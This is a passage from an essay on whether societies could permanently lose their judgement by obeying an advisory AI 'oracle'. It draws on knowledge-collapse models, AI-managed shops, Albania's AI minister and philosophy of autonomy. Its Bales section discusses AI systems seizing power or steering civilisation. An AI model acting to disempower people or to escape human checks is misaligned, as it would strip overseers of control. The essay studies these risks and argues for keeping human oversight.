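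People who lose a skill through disuse can probably recover it. Since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments in the 1880s, psychologists have known that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. A hydrologist who hasn't planned a pump schedule for five years would probably need weeks or months to regain the skill, while a new graduate would need years to learn it. But a workforce keeps this advantage only while it includes people who once had the skill. Bainbridge already worried that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

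The speed of the decline also matters, and nobody has measured it for work like the hydrologist's. Suppose she starts out catching 80% of the oracle's bad plans and loses a tenth of her remaining ability each year without practice. After about fifteen months she would drop below 70%, which is roughly the point at which a second oracle becomes the better check, on the figures used earlier to compare the two. If she lost only a fiftieth each year, she would stay above 70% for six and a half years. An authority could find out which rate was closer by testing her every year on old plans whose results it knew.

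All these studies measure narrow skills, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Spotting a polyp, subtracting fractions and remembering a line of code have little in common with noticing that nobody asked what happens to the wells after year thirty. A doctor might get worse at finding adenomas and still judge well whether a frail patient should have an operation. Go is a richer test, but it has fixed rules and a clear winner, so getting better at it doesn't necessarily improve someone's judgement on a water board.

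This could mean that the studies exaggerate the danger, because people practise general judgement in everything they do. Someone who hands over one task to a machine still has to bring up children, choose friends and settle arguments at work. But in the scenario people ask the oracle about those things too, so they would lose the practice that may protect users of today's tools.

Some parts of judgement might decay while others improve. If the oracle handled the engineering, the board could spend its meetings arguing about the river, and its members might become better at weighing what they care about. But they would need some knowledge of engineering to do this well. A member who no longer understands the wells can't tell how much harm a cheaper tariff would do to the river without asking the oracle.

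## Could a whole society lose the ability to judge and be unable to recover it?

A water authority that has lost its judgement can hire a hydrologist from another city, as long as another city still has one. In Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, there is no such expert left to hire. People live underground in a worldwide Machine that feeds them and carries their conversations. Every year, each worker understands more about his own duties and less about his neighbour's. The people who understood the whole Machine have died, and although they left full directions, each of their successors has mastered only a part of them.

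The first sign of trouble is a gasping sound in the music. Vashti, a lecturer, complains to the committee in charge of the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else. When nothing happens, she threatens to go to the Central Committee and learns that she can do so only through the committee she is complaining about. People get used to the gasps, and later to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater. Then beds all over the world stop appearing, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. A famous lecturer asks everyone to wait patiently until it recovers.

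By then people have also given up their ways of finding things out for themselves. They have abolished the respirators they needed for visits to the surface, and the same lecturer has told audiences to prefer second-hand ideas, or better still tenth-hand ones. Unlike an oracle, the Machine does the physical work too, so people in the oracle scenario would still have practical skills, such as making a bed. But they would share Vashti's problem if they could investigate a fault in the oracle's advice only by asking the oracle.

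The underground civilisation dies, but Vashti's son Kuno has met people living on the surface and believes they will never restart the Machine. Humanity can recover in this story because a few outcasts have learned to live without it.

### How good advice could use up shared knowledge

Forster imagined such a collapse. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how ordinary incentives could lead to one. In the model, "knowledge collapse" is a steady state in which shared general knowledge has vanished, although personal advice remains good.

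General knowledge, such as how aquifers work or how a disease spreads, is useful to a whole community. Context-specific knowledge, such as the condition of one city's wells or one patient's symptoms, concerns a single case. Good decisions need both, and people usually acquire them together. An engineer who spends a week finding out why her city's well has turned salty solves the city's problem and also learns something about salty wells in general, which other engineers can use if she writes it up.

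Her city pays for the whole week but gets only the first benefit, so even without AI, engineers do less of this work than would be best for everyone. If an AI can explain the salty well in a minute, she has little reason to spend a week on it, and the other engineers get nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues call their AI "agentic", but it only makes recommendations in their model, so the model applies equally well to an oracle.

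### The equations

Each generation inherits a stock of general knowledge, X. This is a precision, so a higher X means that people's estimates of the general facts are closer to the truth. Each person estimates one general quantity and one personal quantity, and an estimate counts as right if it is off by no more than one unit. The precision of the personal estimate is

Y = P + L × e + A

P is what people know about their own case at the start, e is their effort, L is how much a unit of effort teaches them about that case, and A is the accuracy of the AI's advice. The stock that the next generation inherits, X′, follows from

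1/X′ = 1/(X + K × N × e) + D

K is how much a unit of effort adds to general knowledge, and N is the number of people who pool what they learn. D is how much the general facts change between generations, as new diseases appear or new technology replaces old. AI accuracy does not appear in this equation because it affects general knowledge only by changing how much effort people make.

A person's payoff is

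U = V × G(X) + W × G(X) × G(Y) − e^α/α

G gives the probability that an estimate of a given precision is right. V is the value of getting the general part right, and W is the extra value of getting the personal part right too. The last term is the cost of effort, which rises faster when α is larger. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that getting only the personal part right is worth nothing, just as a doctor who observes every symptom but knows no medicine can't treat the patient.

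People choose the effort at which a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

e^(α − 1) = W × L × G(X) × g(Y)

Here g(Y) is how much a little extra precision raises the chance of being right, and it shrinks as Y grows. Effort therefore becomes more rewarding as general knowledge increases and less rewarding as AI advice improves.

Whether this leads to a trap depends on the elasticity of effort, which equals 1/(α − 1) and measures how sharply people cut their effort when its reward falls. If the elasticity is below 4, any remaining general knowledge grows back to a single stable level. If it is above 4, a community whose general knowledge falls below a tipping point will see it decline to zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy this happens to every community, however much it knew at the start.

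An elasticity of 4 is very high, since it means people cut their effort to a sixteenth when the reward for it halves. Even with a low elasticity, the stable level of general knowledge sinks towards zero as the AI's accuracy increases without limit, but a community that gave up its AI could always recover.

### An invented community

The figures below are invented but follow the equations. They assume an elasticity of 5 and decisions that pay off only if both parts are right. (The other values are P = 1, L = 4, K × N = 1,000, D = 0.25, V = 0 and W = 1.) A person who makes no effort gets the personal part right 68% of the time without AI, 84% with a moderately accurate AI (A = 1) and 92% with a more accurate one (A = 2).

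| | General part right | Personal part right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 95% | 76% | 73% |
| Moderate AI, long run | 91% | 85% | 77% |
| Strong AI, first generation | 95% | 92% | 87% |
| Strong AI, third generation | 77% | 92% | 70% |
| Strong AI, tenth generation | 51% | 92% | 47% |

The first generation with the strong AI does best, because it combines excellent advice with general knowledge that earlier generations worked for. It also cuts its effort by more than 99%. The second generation is still better off than people were without AI, but the third is worse off. In the long run, the share of good decisions falls to zero.

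Nobody in this community makes a mistake by not learning more, since one person's extra learning would barely change the shared stock of knowledge. Anyone who tested the AI would also find its advice as accurate as ever.

The example also shows why welfare can fall as AI gets more accurate. Replacing the moderate AI with the strong one raises accuracy on the personal part from 85% to 92%, and further improvements would add less and less because accuracy can't exceed 100%. But the loss of general knowledge makes every decision worse, and it keeps growing. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, under a fairly mild condition on what people know at the start, welfare rises with AI accuracy up to some level, possibly zero, and falls beyond it.

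### A moratorium, a cap and better pooling

Acemoglu and colleagues propose two remedies. In the first, a regulator blocks all of the AI's recommendations until people have rebuilt their general knowledge, then allows them again but permanently caps their accuracy by adding random noise.

If the tenth generation in the example gave up its AI, it would get both parts right only 36% of the time, compared with 47% if it kept the AI. The next generation would get the general part right 93% of the time and both parts right 71% of the time. So the people who would have to agree to the moratorium would be worse off under it. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an endless future, and a few bad generations don't affect that average, but voters would care about them a great deal.

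The recovery also seems too quick. In the model, a generation can start learning at full speed as soon as the AI is gone, without teachers or anyone who remembers how to do the work. A real society with no hydrologists would have to train its first ones with no hydrologist to teach them, which could take much longer. A moratorium would also not restore general knowledge if it had already fallen below the tipping point that applies without AI.

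A cap has its own problems. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that no developer has a reason to make its own product worse, and that a country acting alone would put itself at a disadvantage. They think limits within particular professions are more realistic, since some professions already restrict who may give advice and in what form. Even there, a regulator would have to defend wrong diagnoses caused by noise it had added.

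The second remedy is to pool human knowledge better, which always raises welfare in the model. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the paper, gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples. If ten times as many people in the invented community pooled what they learned, the strong AI would no longer cause a collapse, and people would get both parts right 74% of the time in the long run. But the AI accuracy a very large community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of its size, so each further gain in accuracy requires multiplying the pool again.

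How people pool their knowledge also matters. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. Several systems trained on local or specialised data improved learning in every environment they modelled, while replacing them with a single global system made learning worse in at least one respect. By that result, one oracle advising everybody would be a poor substitute for many professional communities.

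There is some evidence that public sharing has already declined. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. That fits the model, but the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count it. Nobody has observed the whole process across a whole society.

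### Grandmothers and other people who keep learning

Everyone in the model lives for one period and wants the same things. Hollis Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that real generations overlap and that some people devote themselves mainly to passing on knowledge. Robbins borrows the grandmother example from anthropology. In every human population studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age, and they remain productive and help younger relatives survive. A senior engineer who trains apprentices could also be a "grandmother" in this sense. Good AI advice doesn't weaken her reasons to train them, because she isn't doing it to solve a problem of her own.

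In the model, Robbins would add a constant supply of general knowledge that doesn't depend on everyone else's effort, so that knowledge could no longer settle at zero. Even a small supply would prevent a collapse in the invented community with the strong AI. If such experts contributed about 0.5% of what the whole population used to contribute, people would get both parts right 68% of the time in the long run, compared with 73% without AI.

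This is a strong objection to the bleakest version of the result. However, if young engineers never do the work that would make them experts, no experts will be left once the current ones retire. Robbins proposes paid positions for experienced practitioners, who would audit AI output and turn the failures they found into new standards. Such jobs would help, but somebody would also have to pay younger people through the years of practice that qualify them.

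Kallel and El Louadi add that Acemoglu and colleagues never measured the elasticity of effort, on which the trap depends, and that it probably differs between occupations. Doctors and lawyers keep studying because of licences, reputation and the risk of being sued, but someone looking up how to repair a tap has no such reasons. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that high professional standards make effort less elastic, so a society might keep its medical knowledge while losing much of its other knowledge.

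People might also recover by noticing failures. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying need not make a population more successful on average, because copiers don't track changes in the world. The paradox remained when people could copy an AI, but disappeared when they could relearn for themselves after a copied answer failed. An oracle's users could do this when a pipe still leaks after a repair, but they would struggle to do it with a thirty-year plan, because its failure might not show for decades.

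### If AI produces general knowledge itself

The basic model assumes that only human effort produces general knowledge, but AI can clearly produce some too. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-trusted assumption about how hard a certain logic problem is. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

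Acemoglu and colleagues include this possibility in an extension. They add a term, S, for general knowledge that AI creates without human effort:

1/X′ = 1/(X + K × N × e + S) + D

General knowledge then never falls to zero, although more accurate personal advice still reduces it. Suppose AI in the invented community supplied about a tenth as much general knowledge per generation as people did before AI. With the strong AI, people would get both parts right 84% of the time in the long run, well above the original 73%. But they would make less than 1% of their former effort, so they would learn almost nothing for themselves.

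The extension works best where a machine can check its own results, as it can in mathematics and games. No program can verify a thirty-year water plan the way it can verify a proof. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that where checking is slow or costly, AI trained on its own output may just repeat itself. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026) models how this kind of degradation could make people worse off.

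The equations also assume that people understand the general knowledge they inherit. That was reasonable for the refutation, because experts could still simplify it. If no one could follow such results, the knowledge would exist only in the oracle, and a society might have excellent science without being able to judge any of it.

An oracle could also avoid the economic collapse by giving advice that people can use without understanding it. In the model, a personal recommendation is worthless unless its user has the general knowledge to apply it, but a finished pump schedule works whether or not the chair understands aquifers. The model is therefore more useful for understanding why people would stop learning than for predicting whether their water would run out.

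### Why an institution might not dare to refuse

A society could keep plenty of capable people and still give them strong reasons not to use their judgement. If the hydrologist doubts a recommendation but follows it and the wells turn salty, she did what any other authority would have done, whereas if she rejects it and they turn salty, she may have to explain in court why she overruled an adviser that is almost always right. Kallel and El Louadi observe that liability now encourages professionals to keep their skills up, but it would discourage them from doing so if courts began to treat disagreement with the oracle as negligence.

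Speed adds to the pressure. A board that needs three months to examine a plan can examine four a year. If the oracle sends one a week, the board must either delay the other 48 or sign them without proper examination. Competition makes the delay more expensive, because a company that pays people to check its AI has higher costs than one that doesn't, and until something goes wrong, its customers see only the higher price.

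The economist Thiemo Fetzer argues in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop* that markets already reward private predictions far more than the slow work of checking claims and building shared knowledge. Fetzer wants universities and public agencies to reward people for verifying claims and for making claims that others can audit and contest. People would then give up less by exercising their own judgement, though they would still face time pressure.

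### Working for an AI manager

In a few workplaces, people already carry out what an AI decides. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave control of it to an agent called Luna. According to blooloop, Luna chose the shop's products, prices, opening hours and decor, and interviewed and hired the staff. But Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, as Fortune (2026) reported.

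In August 2026 the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reported that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had also forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) called the dismissal the first time an AI had fired a human, but humans kept the final say. They probably kept effective control too, since anyone can judge a record of 17 late arrivals.

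Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona orders the supplies. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

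Mona actually made these purchases, and the staff caught the mistakes because they knew more about food than it did. They could also refuse to put an egg in the oven without risking a lawsuit. These experiments show that people will work under an AI manager, but we can learn little from them about whether people would dare to contradict one that was usually better than they were.

### Albania's AI minister

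Albania's case sounds much closer to the scenario, but there was no evidence that its AI "minister", Diella, had a real part in decisions. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister in September 2025 and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found that the president's decree did not list Diella in the cabinet and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. Diella was still answering simple questions on a government website.

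*World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported in February that Diella was technically still a chatbot. The one contrary account, from Charter97 (2026), cites an analysis by experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations, who said Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. That is hard to reconcile with the government's own statements. In a later speech, reproduced in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that work on the new procurement system was only about to begin. In August, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) still said that Diella would "eventually" evaluate tenders. On the available evidence, Diella has not yet decided who wins a public contract.

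Rama described a larger future role for Diella, saying that it would oversee technical specifications, spending limits and the evaluation of bids. The government page adds that humans will still make the decisions. But an official who receives a finished specification, a price limit and a ranking of the bids would be in much the same position as the water board's chair, and would need colleagues with the skill and time to assess the bids independently.

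The official would also need to know who controls the system. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. An honest official who followed the system's rankings without checking them could sign contracts that someone at such an agency had rigged.

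## When would the loss count as a catastrophe?

The loss of human agency and judgement would be an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroyed most of humanity's long-term potential. If a society obeyed an oracle for a century, regretted it and learned to decide for itself again, that would be a great misfortune at most.

### Permanence and scale

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) distinguishes four kinds of existential catastrophe by how they relate to technological maturity, roughly the point at which people have nearly all the productive power and control over nature possible. Humanity might die out before that point. It might survive but never reach maturity, which Bostrom calls permanent stagnation. It might reach maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair, which he calls flawed realisation. Or it might reach maturity with good prospects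 and later ruin them. Permanent stagnation and flawed realisation could both happen without anybody dying.

A world that obeyed the oracle would stagnate if people asked it less ambitious questions with each generation. Flawed realisation is also possible, because the oracle might supply every technology that physics allows to people who no longer had much idea what they wanted it for.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, likewise counts worlds in which people survive but can never recover, but excludes new dark ages, however terrible, if humanity could eventually recover from them. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a comparison from the book that fits the oracle well. Parents who choose not to educate their child cause no immediate suffering, but they may have permanently worsened the child's future. Ord adds that if humanity could do far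 better than it does now, freezing civilisation in its present state would be an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis concludes that such a catastrophe could be slow and might involve no obvious disaster at any point.

Permanence isn't enough, because the loss must also be very large. Ord leaves the threshold vague but says that the greater part of humanity's potential must be gone. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from Forethought, argues that smaller permanent losses can matter as much as existential ones. It splits the effect of an action on the expected value of the future into two parts:

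change in value = (P − P₀) × K₀ + P × (K − K₀)

P₀ and P are the chances of avoiding an existential catastrophe without and with the action. K₀ and K are the values of the future if humanity avoids one. Suppose that obeying an oracle would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90% to 98%, but would make the future 5% less valuable because people no longer ran it. If K₀ is 100, the extra safety adds 8 to the expected value of the future and the lost value subtracts 4.9, so people should obey. If the future became 10% less valuable, the loss would subtract 9.8 and they should refuse. The size of the loss can therefore determine whether people should obey, even when the loss is far too small to be an existential catastrophe.

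People living through the change might not know whether it was permanent. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares definitions that judge an event by its actual outcome with definitions that judge it by the expected loss. Suppose a society has a 30% chance of never escaping its dependence on the oracle, and that never escaping would destroy 90% of the future's value. Nobody alive could tell whether a catastrophe had happened if the definition depended on the actual outcome. The expected loss, however, is 27% of the future's value, which is grave but much less bad than extinction.

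### Dystopias that people choose

Ord describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a world "with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". He distinguishes three types, which are explained in an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a site for discussing how to do good effectively. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the outcome and impose it on everyone else, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the outcome, but no one can escape it alone. In a desired dystopia, most people are content with how they live.

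Scott Alexander describes a dystopia with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system but obeys because the others would kill anyone who didn't. A water authority would face far milder pressure. Every city might prefer that all cities keep their own engineers, but still not want to be the one with expensive water.

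The oracle's users are more likely to end up in a desired dystopia, since they like what they get. Ord's examples include a world that forever fails to recognise some serious harm or injustice. If planters in 1750 had asked an oracle how to run their estates, its excellent answers would have made slavery more profitable. The oracle might also have described the slaves' suffering honestly, but someone would have had to ask and then care about the answer. People came to reject slavery partly by arguing about it for decades. A society that stopped arguing about its values might keep its worst mistakes, even if the oracle answered every question correctly.

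Whether a contented world counts as a dystopia also depends on the moral theory. According to the EA Forum entry, a classical utilitarian might call a world dystopian if everyone in it lived for ever like the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, because vastly more happiness was possible. This standard differs greatly from the everyday meaning of "dystopia". It can also favour the oracle, since people might never live even that well without its advice.

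### What people lose if they obey and prosper

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes two meanings of power. A person has "power over" someone if they can get that person to do things that person wouldn't otherwise do. "Power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and Bales is mostly interested in the capacity to build a flourishing life. Everyone's "power to" can grow at once. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and other people get healthier.

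An oracle that gives good answers would greatly increase people's power to do things. The residents have cheap water, better medicine and presumably happier marriages, so they don't suffer what Bales calls incapacitation. But much of this power would depend on the oracle, and if it failed after forty years, the residents might be able to do less than their grandparents could.

It is less clear whether the oracle has power over its users. Bales uses the political theorist Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who plays where. The players consent, and the coach acts for their good, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales reserves "domination" for illegitimate power over someone. On a strict view, any power over people is domination unless it is used with the aim of benefiting them. On a looser view, it is enough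 that they benefit. A disinterested oracle benefits its users without aiming to, so it would dominate them on the strict view but not on the looser one. The looser view seems better for a machine with no aims, but the strict view may be right for the people who own and train the oracle, since they do have aims.

Bales's third form of disempowerment is disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Of the forms Bales describes, it is the closest to what people would lose by obeying an oracle, even if they prospered. But Bales is writing about AI systems that seize power and don't care whether humans flourish, and mostly leaves open whether disempowerment is bad. An oracle whose advice people follow is more like a case Bales mentions in passing, in which AI systems steer civilisation indirectly by shaping what people believe and want. Bales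 doesn't classify that case as disenfranchisement but thinks it raises similar issues.

### Low agency and permanent loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) distinguishes two easily confused quantities. H is how much effective influence humans have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for a great deal. Q is the probability that humans will keep or regain meaningful influence, given that some hazardous process is under way. There is no agreed way to measure either. H also doesn't measure how influence is distributed among people, so a world run by the oracle's owners might score well above 0.

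Suppose one city follows its oracle in nearly everything, which gives it an H of 0.1. It also trains hydrologists, tests them every year and practises running the pumps without the oracle, so its Q might be 0.95. A second city still makes most of its own decisions, with an H of 0.7, but it has stopped training anybody and its last engineers are about to retire. Its Q might be 0.4. The second city is twelve times as likely to permanently lose the ability to decide for itself, although a visitor would probably worry more about the first.

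A low Q doesn't mean the loss has already happened, and a society's failure to recover within fifty years wouldn't prove that it never could. Anyone who calls the loss permanent has to explain what would keep people from restoring their influence. For an oracle, the explanation might be that shared knowledge had collapsed, as in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, or that nobody wanted the influence back.

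The same paper adds up existential risk along two branches:

total risk = P(C) × (1 − Q_C) + P(existential outcome without C)

C is a civilisation-scale disaster caused by AI, and Q_C is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome after it. If C had a 10% chance of happening and Q_C were 80%, the risk of a permanent outcome following C would be 2%. A 5% chance of slowly losing control without such a disaster would raise the total to 7%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an estimate that covers only disasters could leave out most of the risk from an oracle.

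### Whether a happy, obedient world has lost anything

Even if obedience to the oracle were permanent, people would still have to decide how bad it was. Discussions usually start with Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined scientists who could give a person any experience that person wanted by stimulating their brain while they floated in a tank. The person would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not just experience doing them, and because they want to be a certain kind of person, such as brave or kind, which someone floating in a tank is not.

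Unlike people in Nozick's experience machine, the oracle's users have real pipes and marriages, so a preference for reality doesn't count against the oracle. Nozick also imagined a closer comparison, a "result machine" that produces in the real world any result its user would have produced. He thought something would still be missing, and that the most disturbing thing about such machines was "their living of our lives for us". The water board gets its plans without working them out, as it would with a result machine, but people still lay the pipes.

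People's reactions to these machines may be poor evidence of how much they value reality. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the thought experiment. He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in an experience machine and could leave. About 46% chose to stay when told nothing about their real lives, 50% when told they were really a rich artist in Monaco, and 87% when told they were really a prisoner. If people refused the machine only because they valued reality, far more should have left. Many apparently prefer whatever life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias.

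But this doesn't show that reality has no value for them. About half of the students were willing to give up the only life they knew, including everyone in it, for a real life they knew nothing about. The bias may also lead people today to dislike obeying an oracle because it is unfamiliar, and people who grew up with one to approve of it because they know nothing else. Their contentment in year forty would therefore be weak evidence that they had made a good bargain.

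John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives reasons to regret the loss that don't depend on how people react to a strange machine. Mill argued that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make choices, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who lets the world choose their plan of life, he wrote, needs no faculty except "the ape-like one of imitation". He granted that such a person might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, but asked what their comparative worth as a human being would be. He also imagined automatons that built houses, fought battles and tried legal cases, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange men and women for them.

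Mill thought it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before, but held that adults should interpret other people's experience in their own way. By that standard, a board that questions its oracle for an hour and then decides is doing well. Mill also argued on practical grounds that people differ and find out which ways of living are good by trying them. An oracle that knew what would suit each person would weaken this argument, but not his claim that developing one's own character is part of living well.

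Mill thought the law should refuse to enforce a contract in which someone sells themselves into slavery, because the reason for respecting people's choices is their liberty, and this choice ends it. Similarly, a person may reasonably follow an oracle's advice, but that doesn't entitle a generation to make it impossible for later generations to stop.

Some philosophers reply that welfare is all that matters. If welfare consists of pleasure, a happy obedient person has lost nothing. If it consists of getting what one wants, whether the person has lost anything depends on whether they want to be in charge. If autonomy is itself part of welfare, as other theories hold, the person may be worse off without feeling it.

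The size of the loss also depends on how autonomy combines with other goods. Suppose a free society scores 80 for comfort, health and pleasure and 20 for autonomy, and the oracle raises the 80 to 95 but cuts the 20 to zero. The total falls from 100 to 95, a permanent loss of 5%. For the change to destroy 90% of the value, autonomy would have to score 870, about eleven times as much as comfort, health and pleasure combined. But someone who agrees with Krook that nothing can make up for lost autonomy will object to adding the scores. If the other goods are worth little in a life that somebody else directs, the scores should be multiplied instead, and losing autonomy would destroy nearly all the value.

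The technical definitions are compatible with both positions. Greaves writes that people generally worry about outcomes with far less total welfare, but allows in a footnote that a large enough loss of some other value could count. She also argues that, from an impartial point of view, the replacement of humans by another intelligent and sentient species need not be a catastrophe, which would mean that human control isn't essential to a good future.

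*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, science advances, and war has ended. By ordinary moral intuition, this world has at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible one. A world that obeys a good oracle could fit this description, because it doesn't specify who makes the plans. Most people would therefore probably see permanent obedience to a good oracle as a real loss, but not one comparable to extinction.

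### Four cases

The table shows whether the loss is a catastrophe on each main view in four cases. The cases differ in whether the oracle's answers are sound or gravely faulty, and in whether people could stop obeying it.

| | Sound, reversible | Sound, irreversible | Faulty, reversible | Faulty, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An oracle keeps humans in charge | Good | Bad, since humans are no longer in charge | A mistake that people can correct | Catastrophe |
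| Obedience hides disasters | Good so far, but unsafe | Good only while the luck lasts | Harmful until somebody notices | Catastrophe |
| Losing the decision is itself the catastrophe | A serious loss | Catastrophe | A serious loss, with other harm added | Catastrophe |
| Better advice is harmless or a tolerable cost | Good | Good, or worth the price | A reason to get a better oracle | Catastrophe |

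All four views agree about the last column, provided the faults are bad enough to ruin most of the future.

They also largely agree that neither reversible case is an existential catastrophe. Krook would still condemn the case with sound answers, as one can condemn a guardianship that a judge could end tomorrow. In the case with faulty answers, they disagree mainly about how soon people would notice the errors, which is a factual question.

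The deepest disagreement is about the case where the oracle's answers are sound but people can no longer stop obeying it. People who value self-government for its own sake see a catastrophe, while people who care only about results see a success. The case is awkward for defenders of oracles, who recommended the oracle because people could always say no. No experiment on how often people accept a chatbot's answers could settle the disagreement, since it could persist even if both sides agreed on every fact about the city.

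In practice nobody gets to choose a column, and the residents may find out whether they can stop obeying only by trying.

### When a reversible loss makes a permanent one more likely

A society could also move from one column to another. An interviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books described Ord's "risk factors" as things that won't end humanity themselves but could make it much more susceptible to whatever might. Loss of judgement could be a risk factor. Even if people could always regain their judgement within twenty years, they might do something irreversible first.

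In an invented example, an oracle has a 2% chance each decade of recommending something that would permanently ruin the future. A society that still exercised its judgement would catch 60% of these recommendations, and one that had stopped would catch none. Over a century, the chance of ruin would be about 8% for the first society and 18% for the second. The second society would have no particular reason to retrain its experts, although it could do so in any of those decades.

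Ord argues that existential risks call for foresight instead of trial and error, because they allow no second chance. People who rely on an oracle usually become more careful only after they have seen it make mistakes. That can work when bad advice causes a leaking pipe, but not when it ends their ability to learn.

Bales argues that humanity is safer from extinction because people who care whether it survives now make many important decisions. If AI systems without that concern shaped civilisation instead, this protection would disappear. People who obeyed an AI oracle would still care, but their concern would offer little protection if they couldn't tell which of its recommendations threatened humanity's survival.

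Ord's account of the Soviet submarine B-59 shows how much one refusal can matter. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships were dropping small depth charges to force the submarine to the surface. The crew had no radio contact and didn't know whether war had begun. The captain ordered them to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the other three submarines in the group, the consent of those two officers would have been enough to launch it. But Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board B-59. He refused his consent and persuaded the captain to surface.

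Arkhipov had the final say and used his own judgement. An officer who had agreed to every order for twenty years would have had the same formal power but might have consented. The case also shows how human judgement can fail, because two of the three men who had to agree before firing did agree. An oracle with the information that there was no war would have advised all three against firing, and they would have been right to follow that advice.

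The comparison therefore also depends on how much good advice the human check rejects. In the example with the century of advice, keeping the check lowers the risk of ruin by about 11 percentage points. Full obedience would be safer if the same people also rejected so much good advice that they added more than 11 points of risk from pandemics or wars. Nobody knows the real figures. But keeping a few people who could catch an irreversible mistake, while everyone else followed the oracle on ordinary matters, would take few resources and preserve most of the benefit of its advice.

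Someone would also need a regular occasion to ask whether to continue the arrangement. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests clauses that make major international laws lapse unless governments renew them. A city could apply the same rule to its oracle by holding a vote every ten years, after a trial month without the oracle's advice. The trial month would matter more than the vote, because without that month the board would probably ask the oracle whether to renew.
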